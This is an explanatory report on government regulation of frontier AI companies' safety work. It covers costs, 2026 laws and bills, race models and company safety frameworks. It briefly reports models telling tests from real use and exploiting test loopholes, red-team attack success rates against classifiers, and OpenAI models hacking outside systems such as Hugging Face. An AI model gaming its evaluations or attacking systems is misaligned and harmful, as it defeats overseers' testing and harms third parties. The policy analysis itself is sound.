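# Government regulation of AI companies' safety decisions, and how to write rules for a fast-moving industry

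## What AI safety work costs and which rules exist

Governments regulate AI companies' safety decisions through laws, agreements and court judgments that influence how the companies test, protect and release their most capable systems. Until recently companies made these decisions alone, and they mostly still do. But by December 2026 the European Union was enforcing a statute on AI models, three US states had passed their own laws, six companies had signed an accord with the White House, and members of Congress had drafted bills that would let a federal regulator block a model's release.

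Supporters of government rules on AI safety argue that safety work takes money and time, that a company racing its rivals is tempted to do less of it, and that people outside the company would bear much of the harm if something went wrong. Opponents answer that nobody yet knows which safety methods work well enough to put into law, and that a rule can become outdated, or end up serving the biggest companies, before it does any good.

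### What a frontier developer does

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and answering scientific questions, whereas older AI systems did one. A company that trains frontier models is a frontier developer. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models.

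To make a model, the developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and runs a program that adjusts them until the network predicts text well. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Several laws measure it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. Further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions, reason at length and use other software. After that, the developer usually sells access over the internet, and every answer the model gives uses more computing power. Some developers instead publish the weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the model and can't be undone.

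Chips are an important cost of AI safety work, because a chip running a safety test can't be used at the same time to train the next model or serve customers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

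### The safety work and its price

Before release, a developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network by itself. The developer also pays people to attack the model's defences (red-teaming) and checks whether the model deceives its users. This work takes some computing power and a lot of expert time, since few people can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work.

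Delay is often the larger cost. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company said it had spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned", and more than 50 outside experts probed it for weaknesses. Some of that time went into work that any company would do on a new product, so safety work alone took less than six months. Still, if a new model would outsell its rivals for six months before they matched it, a two-month delay for testing would use up a third of that advantage.

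The same amount of testing also gives developers less confidence than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. To be as sure as before, developers have to build more elaborate tests.

Test results can lead to further spending. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate model that checks requests and answers and stops the exchange when it detects forbidden material. It uses computing power on each query and sometimes blocks legitimate requests.

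Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that they had run 10,000 machine-written attacks against one of the company's Claude models. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the computing cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer design that added only about 1% to computing cost. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the drop in computing cost is large enough to matter to anyone drafting a rule, because a law requiring the 2025 design would have held every developer to the higher cost.

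AI companies also have to protect their models from theft. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without its owner's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US policy research organisation RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack that file and describes five levels of security, from one meant to stop amateurs to one meant to stop the most capable states. To reach a higher level, a company keeps the weights on fewer machines, gives fewer employees access to them, and vets both its staff and its hardware. These measures cost money. They also slow down researchers, who have to wait for permissions and can't move data freely, and AI companies compete on how fast their researchers can run experiments. Developers do have a commercial motive to prevent theft, since the weights are their most valuable property. But that motive is limited by what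 the model is worth to the company, and someone who used a stolen model to attack a power grid could cause other people far greater losses.

The last kind of work is research into methods that don't yet exist or don't work well: training a model to keep reliably to its developer's intended goals, reading its internal workings, and supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. This research needs the same scarce people and chips as work on making models more capable. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to one such programme over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. The pledge indicates how big the company once thought the job was, but it is weak evidence of how much computing power the programme used. Published safety research also helps rivals who paid nothing for it, which weakens the business case for doing it.

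The line between safety work and other work is too blurred for anyone to add up these costs into a safety budget and compare companies. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and sellable. A security team protects the company's trade secrets as well as the public. If a law told companies to spend a fixed share of revenue on safety, the cheapest way to comply would be to relabel work they already do as safety work.

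### Five responses open to a government

In a voluntary agreement, companies make promises to a government but face no legal penalty for breaking them. These agreements are quick to make, because no legislature has to vote, and the companies help write the terms. The White House Accord is one such agreement. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that it carries no penalties for a missed deadline. A company can also make promises to the public by publishing a safety framework, which is a policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

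A disclosure law lets a company choose its safety practices but requires it to publish them and report incidents. Customers, journalists, legislators and anyone else who reads the documents can then put pressure on the company, and prosecutors can act if it fails to publish or publishes something false.

A binding technical standard specifies what a developer has to do, such as which tests to run and what result is good enough, instead of leaving that choice to the company. Whoever writes the standard has to know the right answer first, and much of AI safety has no settled test. The EU's version is the harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has recognised. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law.

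Pre-release approval, or licensing, means that a company may not release a model until a public authority agrees. Most countries treat new medicines this way. A milder arrangement gives the authority only a power to block, so the company may release the model unless the authority objects. If the authority is slow or undecided, the company has to wait under the first arrangement but can go ahead under the second.

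Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. It requires nothing of a company before release, but the prospect of paying encourages the company to prevent harm. A developer that sees a 1% chance of a $5 billion judgment has a reason to spend up to $50 million to remove that chance, and no official needs to know which precaution is best. This incentive fails if the company could never pay the judgment or if victims could not prove what caused their loss.

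Actual laws and bills mix these kinds of rules. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US House of Representatives, combines government standards, a power to block releases, and liability for harm models do to third parties.

### The main measures in December 2026

| Place | Measure | Kind | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
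| European Union | AI Act | Binding rules, supported by technical standards | Published July 2024, amended 2026 | Partly in force; full effect August 2028 |
| California | SB 53 | Disclosure law | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Disclosure law | Signed December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois | Frontier AI law | Disclosure law | 2026 | Enacted |
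| United States | White House Accord | Voluntary agreement | Signed 29 September 2026 | Under way; first deadline 31 December 2026 |
| United States | SAFE AI Act | Binding standards, power to block, liability | Draft text 2 December 2026 | Discussion draft |
| United States | FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, power to block | July 2026, since revised | First version in House committee |
| United States | MONITOR Act | Pre-release approval | 3 December 2026 | Announced for introduction in the Senate |
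| China | Planned AI legislation | Not settled | None yet | In preparation |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Binding rules | Passed December 2024 | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Its rules for high-risk systems, meaning AI in listed sensitive areas or in the safety parts of regulated products, will apply from December 2027 and August 2028. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

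*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress has passed none of the three federal bills. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the original bill to committee on 23 July. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, without the Republican who co-led the first version. The SAFE AI Act's bipartisan sponsors published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They published a full draft on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to releases carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues note that all three bills would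 create a regulator inside the Commerce Department.

Another group of senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, has been negotiating a bill that would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. When Stan wrote about the talks in September, the negotiators had not published any text.

### Two questions

Whether competition makes AI companies spend too little on safety depends partly on what counts as too little. A company that considers only its own finances stops adding precautions when the next dollar spent would save it less than a dollar. The public would want it to continue until the next dollar prevented less than a dollar of harm across everyone affected. These stopping points differ because of what economists call an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in making it. How large the gap is for AI companies, and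 whether competition widens it, are partly empirical questions. Companies have some reason to be careful even without new laws, because they also lose customers and face lawsuits when their products fail.

Even if competition creates a real problem, government rules may come too late to help or require the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

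The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Council and the Parliament later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the last rules will apply seven years after the proposal. American drafters hope to be quicker, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Bengio and colleagues report that over about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing some programming tasks that take a person under 10 minutes to reliably completing some that take about half an hour. If the length of those tasks kept tripling each year, it would grow about fivefold in 18 months.

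## Why a company that competes may spend too little on safety

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100, and each must decide whether to test its AI model for dangerous abilities before release. If both test, each gets 50 and the chance of a serious accident is 2%. If only one tests, the other reaches customers first and gets 70, the firm that tested gets 30, and the chance of an accident rises to 6%. If neither tests, neither gets ahead, so each still gets 50, but the chance of an accident is 10%. An accident wipes out both firms' shares, whichever firm caused it, and costs people outside the firms 1,000.

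A firm's expected income is its share of the market multiplied by the chance that no accident happens.

| What the firms do | Chance of an accident | Firm A expects | Firm B expects | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 2% | 49 | 49 | 20 |
| A skips, B tests | 6% | 65.8 | 28.2 | 60 |
| A tests, B skips | 6% | 28.2 | 65.8 | 60 |
| Both skip | 10% | 45 | 45 | 100 |

Firm A gains 16.8 by skipping the tests, whatever B does. If B tests, A gets 65.8 by skipping and 49 by testing. If B skips, A gets 45 by skipping and 28.2 by testing. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip. Each then gets 45 instead of the 49 it would get if both tested, and the expected loss to outsiders rises from 20 to 100. Both firms already know the risks exactly, so better information about accidents would not change what they do.

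### The contest and the externality

Two things go wrong in this example. The companies compete for market share, and outsiders bear most of the damage (an externality).

Competition would lead both firms to skip testing even if outsiders lost nothing. Neither firm was counting the outsiders' loss, so removing it doesn't change their calculations, and each still loses 4. In this case the firms hurt only themselves, and both would earn more under a rule that made them both test.

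If outsiders are counted again but the firms no longer compete, each firm's share of the market is worth 50 whether or not it tests. Skipping the test wins no customers and adds 4 percentage points to the chance of losing that 50, an expected loss of 2. A firm will therefore test only if the test costs it less than 2. But the same test also saves its rival 2 and outsiders 40. If the test cost 10, the firm would skip it, even though testing would leave everyone together 34 better off. Even a monopoly would pay no more than 4, so ending competition would barely reduce this part of the problem.

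Two competing firms have a reason to agree on testing if they can enforce the agreement, but they have no reason to agree to count outsiders' losses, because that would only cost them money. A rule that bound firm A alone would leave A with 28.2 and B with 65.8, and would remove only half of the extra risk.

The dilemma can disappear with other numbers. A firm gains by skipping only if that raises its market share by more than about 2.1 percentage points. With the shares at 70 and 30, it also stops gaining once each firm's skipping adds more than 28 percentage points to the chance of an accident. Whether AI companies face this dilemma therefore depends on how much business they win by releasing faster and how much of the danger they bear themselves.

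### More rivals, and what they know about each other

Much of the research on AI races builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system works. If the system doesn't work, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

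The teams may also care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues call this "enmity" and measure it from 0 to 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of a team with an enmity of 0.4, which regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a team regards losing the race as just as bad as a disaster.

A team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. In equilibrium these effects balance. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams (or complete safety, if that figure is above 1). If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. The leader can therefore take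 full precautions when it is far ahead, but gives up nearly all of them when a rival is close behind.

At a maximum capability of 2, the highest possible capability gives a team twice the advantage of dropping every precaution. With this maximum and an enmity of 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 60% |
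| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, mainly because the leader is more likely to have someone close behind. The exception is at higher levels of capability when teams know only their own strength, because weak teams are then the ones that gamble, and in a large field the winner is unlikely to be weak. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result about the number of competitors with a different model. In this model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts it toward speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach their goal.

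Lower enmity makes the race safer. With five teams that know nothing, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Bova and colleagues study one way to lower it, a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Suppose the winner must donate half of its prize, and every team has a fairly low enmity of 0.4 toward the causes that receive it. By their formula, an enmity of 1 between the teams then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625 would without the promise. A leader half a point ahead would raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.8.

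The result about information is more awkward for people who favour transparency, because it implies that companies take fewer precautions when they can see how close their rivals are. But each team in this model chooses only once, so no team can see a rival cutting corners and respond.

### When rivals can respond

Developers make these choices repeatedly, and a company thinking of speeding up has to consider that its rivals may speed up too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when that possibility is enough to keep two firms that care only about profit from speeding up.

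In the model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capability, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than the threshold rises.

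Whether a firm holds back depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from racing. Suppose, for illustration, that racing adds 30 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth if its rival doesn't change course, but that when both race, each firm's profit grows only 10 points a year faster than if both paced themselves. The gain is smaller when both race because each firm loses business to a rival that is also moving faster.

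If racing carries a disaster risk below 10% a year, both firms race. They would race even if they could sign a binding agreement to slow down, because each earns more when both race. Between 10% and 30%, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone, so each races if it expects the other to. Above 30%, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

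Opponents of regulation can fairly cite this result: when the danger to the companies themselves is high enough, self-interest can hold them back without any government. But a 5% yearly risk of disaster is not high enough in this illustration. The firms still find racing worthwhile at that level, though most people outside them would be horrified by the risk. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they note that firms would find restraint easier if they took any of society's losses into account. The firms also keep racing if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth.

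*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found a comparable pattern using a different kind of model, in which developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more. In a short race where cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, safe development becomes dominant without regulation if the risk of a setback is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if they were all safe, but they drift into cutting corners, so regulation helps. Below 33%, forcing them to be safe lowers their average payoff. That payoff again leaves out harm to the public, so a policy maker who counted it would want rules at lower levels of risk too.

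Mutual restraint also requires each firm to know what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which rivals can't see it. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that races in secret for six months builds a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rivals can react. Pacing fails at low risk however short the delay, holds at high risk however long the delay, and holds in between only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

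This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found, because they modeled a race in which each company chooses only once. In such a race, a company that knows a rival is close has a reason to gamble. When companies can respond to each other over time, the same knowledge also lets them punish cheating. AI development looks more like the repeated case, at least until some company believes it is about to win for good.

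In an earlier model that adds trust, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop for good but can't be sure that their rival ever would. If each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race until disaster comes. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Detecting a rival's stop faster can do harm in this case, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. They quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both men meant what they said, their companies are in the moderate-trust case, where both would prefer to slow down but neither can do it alone.

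### How large the effect might be

These models show the direction of the incentives but not their size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to estimate the size. It models three developers during a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers, with safety research fixed at 5%. The risk of catastrophe rises as AI models become more capable and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any developer destroys all three. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5.

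| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule on research for all three | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the hazard for a developer to accept it. Under a common rule that maximises the developers' joint profit, the figure is 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving the money later. A developer acting alone would require 0.75 points, because it bears only a third of the hazard that its own research adds. Competition adds another 7.5 points, because a month's delay also gives the developer's rivals a better chance of winning the prize.

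The share of the danger that is due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each developer must first count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for the remaining 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives three times the weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize.

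One company's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds every company. If one of three developers nearly stopped its capability research, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from binding all three. A requirement to do more safety work has a similar weakness if companies can still choose their speed. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody sped up. But developers would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, so the risk would fall only to 66%.

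Gan also finds that the race would slow to the common pace if every developer published its capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead. He adds that in practice developers publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish too.

The direction of these results is more believable than the figures. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgments about the future. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to match, so the contest's large role results partly from this choice. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's share falls from 91% to 69% if he removes the contest first, from 39% to 20% if he removes it second, and from 65% to 44% on average.

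If the chance is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10%. He reasonably argues that the chance should be higher during an all-out race than in such general estimates, but the calibration is of little use to a reader who finds even 12% too high. The 69 months also depend on developers cutting capability research to 0.06% of their computing power, which is close to a halt. The common rule in the model serves the developers' joint profit. It leaves out losses to the public, which would favour going slower, and the benefits of better AI to customers, which would favour going faster.

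### A race in the laboratory

This assumes that people in a race behave roughly as the mathematics predicts. Data on companies' decisions are scarce, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play the part of companies online, in pairs. In each round both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 units more in that round, whether the opponent chose Safe (2.4 instead of 1) or Unsafe (2 instead of 0.6). The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, for an average of nine.

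The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who had chosen it every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main predictions failed. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a prediction that a higher maximum risk would make players act more safely, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The result in the title comes from patterns the researchers looked for afterwards, so it is more likely to be a fluke.

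The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as if the opponent had just chosen Safe. Being ahead had a smaller effect. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step that a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was borderline (p = 0.048), and it was not statistically significant in a version of the analysis that ignored players' first moves. If the player had just chosen Unsafe while the opponent chose Safe, being ahead no longer made the player's next choice safer.

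There is also a simpler explanation than fear of falling behind. Under the rules described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), only a winner or a tied player faces the setback, so players who expect to lose can collect the extra 1.4 units every round at no risk. A real company that is behind does have less to lose than the leader, but its own accidents can still harm it.

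The experiment supports the assumption that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, which is how a race can spread from one careless company to the others. But every pair in the experiment competed, so it can't show whether people would have been safer without a rival. Setbacks hurt only the player, which leaves out the externality. The players were also people recruited online for a short game, without a board, customers or a legal department. Pham and colleagues repeated the game with language models as the players, but the models often lost track of the score or miscalculated payoffs, so their choices add little evidence about people.

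### Why the market may reward safety

Opponents of new rules object to the two-firm example's assumption that skipping a test wins business. If customers can tell which product is safer and prefer it, testing wins business instead. Suppose a firm that tests takes 55 when its rival doesn't. If the rival tests, a firm earns 49 by testing and 42.3 by skipping. If the rival skips, the firm earns 51.7 by testing and 45 by skipping. Both firms therefore test, which benefits outsiders even though neither firm considered them.

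The developer also fears its own losses, and frontier developers do test their models in places where no law requires it. But this motive covers only what the company itself could lose, which in the example is 50, while outsiders could lose 1,000.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formalizes the argument about customers. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee, adds further training of its own, and competes for business.

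Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, which saves it money and lets it take sales from its rivals. By his formulas, when three agencies sell similar services (0.8 on a scale where 1 would mean identical), each gains about 2.3 times as much from a cut in its accident costs as the industry does, because its rivals lose the difference. In such a market, the agencies also spend more than would be best for customers and companies combined, by a measure that leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents. But stronger competition can reduce total safety spending, because it lowers profits and so leaves each agency with less to gain.

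The result is the opposite for the provider, whose position is like a frontier developer's. Its safety training benefits every agency, but it recovers only the share of that benefit it can negotiate in fees, so it may spend less than the industry would want. The agencies together would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately, so the money doesn't reach the provider.

Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it leaves out the race between developers. He also excludes catastrophic risks and looks at everyday errors that more training data reliably reduces. For those errors the argument is persuasive, because the business that buys the model is harmed by the mistakes and will look for a better supplier. The argument is much weaker for a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen, because the buyer doesn't suffer that harm and can't easily tell beforehand which model is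 more likely to cause it.

Even in this favourable setting, a legal minimum for safety never lowers total safety spending, and it raises that spending if it is set above what companies would have chosen. Tsoy warns that a very strict minimum could cut profits so much that firms stop using the model or the provider leaves the market.

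## Whether companies' own promises are enough

In September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build protections, whether or not its rivals paused too. In the two-firm example, a company that keeps such a promise loses business to a rival that cuts corners. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. It was worried about having to stop while others carried on, but said it had not yet faced that situation.

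### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards in place before training the model further or releasing it. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels. It described the third, ASL-3, in detail and left the fourth and higher ones mostly blank, because it didn't yet know what much more capable models would need.

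In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds were much blurrier than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with their help. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. In doubtful cases the company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but uncertain evidence did little to persuade other companies or governments to do the same.

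Anthropic had also counted on governments to help, expecting the danger to be obvious by the time models reached the higher levels. It wrote that federal politics had instead turned toward competitiveness and growth. But some of the protections it had in mind are beyond any single company. RAND, for example, considers its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, impossible for now without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its pledge by defining the levels it had left undefined to be easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated their purpose.

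The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, describes the main reason more generally, as a collective action problem in which the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, those companies would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

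The argument that a lone pause makes the world more dangerous is weaker than it sounds. In Gan's model, when one developer nearly halts, the chance of catastrophe falls and its rivals slow down somewhat too. A lone pause could increase the danger only if the company that pauses were much more careful than its rivals, or if its safety research protected everyone and depended on its staying at the frontier. Anthropic evidently believes something like this about itself, but any of its rivals could believe the same.

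The old pledge also had an exception in a footnote. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic admitted how high the overall risk was and pressed the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model should be able to argue convincingly that not even a team backed by a leading state could steal it or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, thorough logs of its own AI development, and regular checks on how its models behave, but it doesn't guarantee that these will meet that standard.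 It sets safety goals in a public roadmap and grades itself on them, but says they are not hard commitments. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The policy's two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix and apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

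| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' protections, and to delay until it does |
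| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one is careless | Nothing specific |

The policy doesn't list the last situation, the close race in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the fewest precautions. For unlisted cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

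Still, a promise to test only if a rival does can give that rival a reason to test, which an unconditional promise can't. Suppose firm A promises to test its model no matter what. Firm B then earns 49 by testing and 65.8 by skipping, so it skips. If A instead promises to test only if B does, and B can't hide what it is doing, B earns 49 by testing and 45 by skipping, so it is better off testing. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis also hold each other back this way when they can observe each other quickly enough.

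Anthropic's version is likely to fail because it requires strong evidence about all competitors, including foreign ones that may publish little about their safeguards. If even one company doesn't disclose its safeguards, the condition is not met. And even a condition that worked perfectly would only bring the firms to the level of safety that suits them jointly, since they don't count the losses of outsiders.

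In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology and hacking. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

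Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, but together they mean that one careless release could lead several companies to loosen their rules without breaking their published policies.

### What companies did under their own rules

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is the best evidence that a safety framework can change a company's behaviour. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical material, and it activated the full set of protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, though it had not established that it had. The company then paid for the computing power the classifiers used on the queries they checked. Anthropic says the framework made these safeguards a condition of launch, so teams had to finish them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later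 adopted similar frameworks, and some companies now use similar classifiers.

Companies have also held models back. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed publishing the weights of a model, saying that it needed more safety tests and that nobody could take the weights back once they were published. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair security flaws before attackers had equally good tools. This was probably the more expensive decision, because Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so the company was using its judgment rather than following a rule it had set in advance.

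However, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had automated much of the testing. Automation would save time on known dangers, but it helps less with abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

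A more serious report, based on company emails obtained by the New York Times, came out in September 2026. In the emails, OpenAI executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks, according to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the executives brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. One victim was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models.

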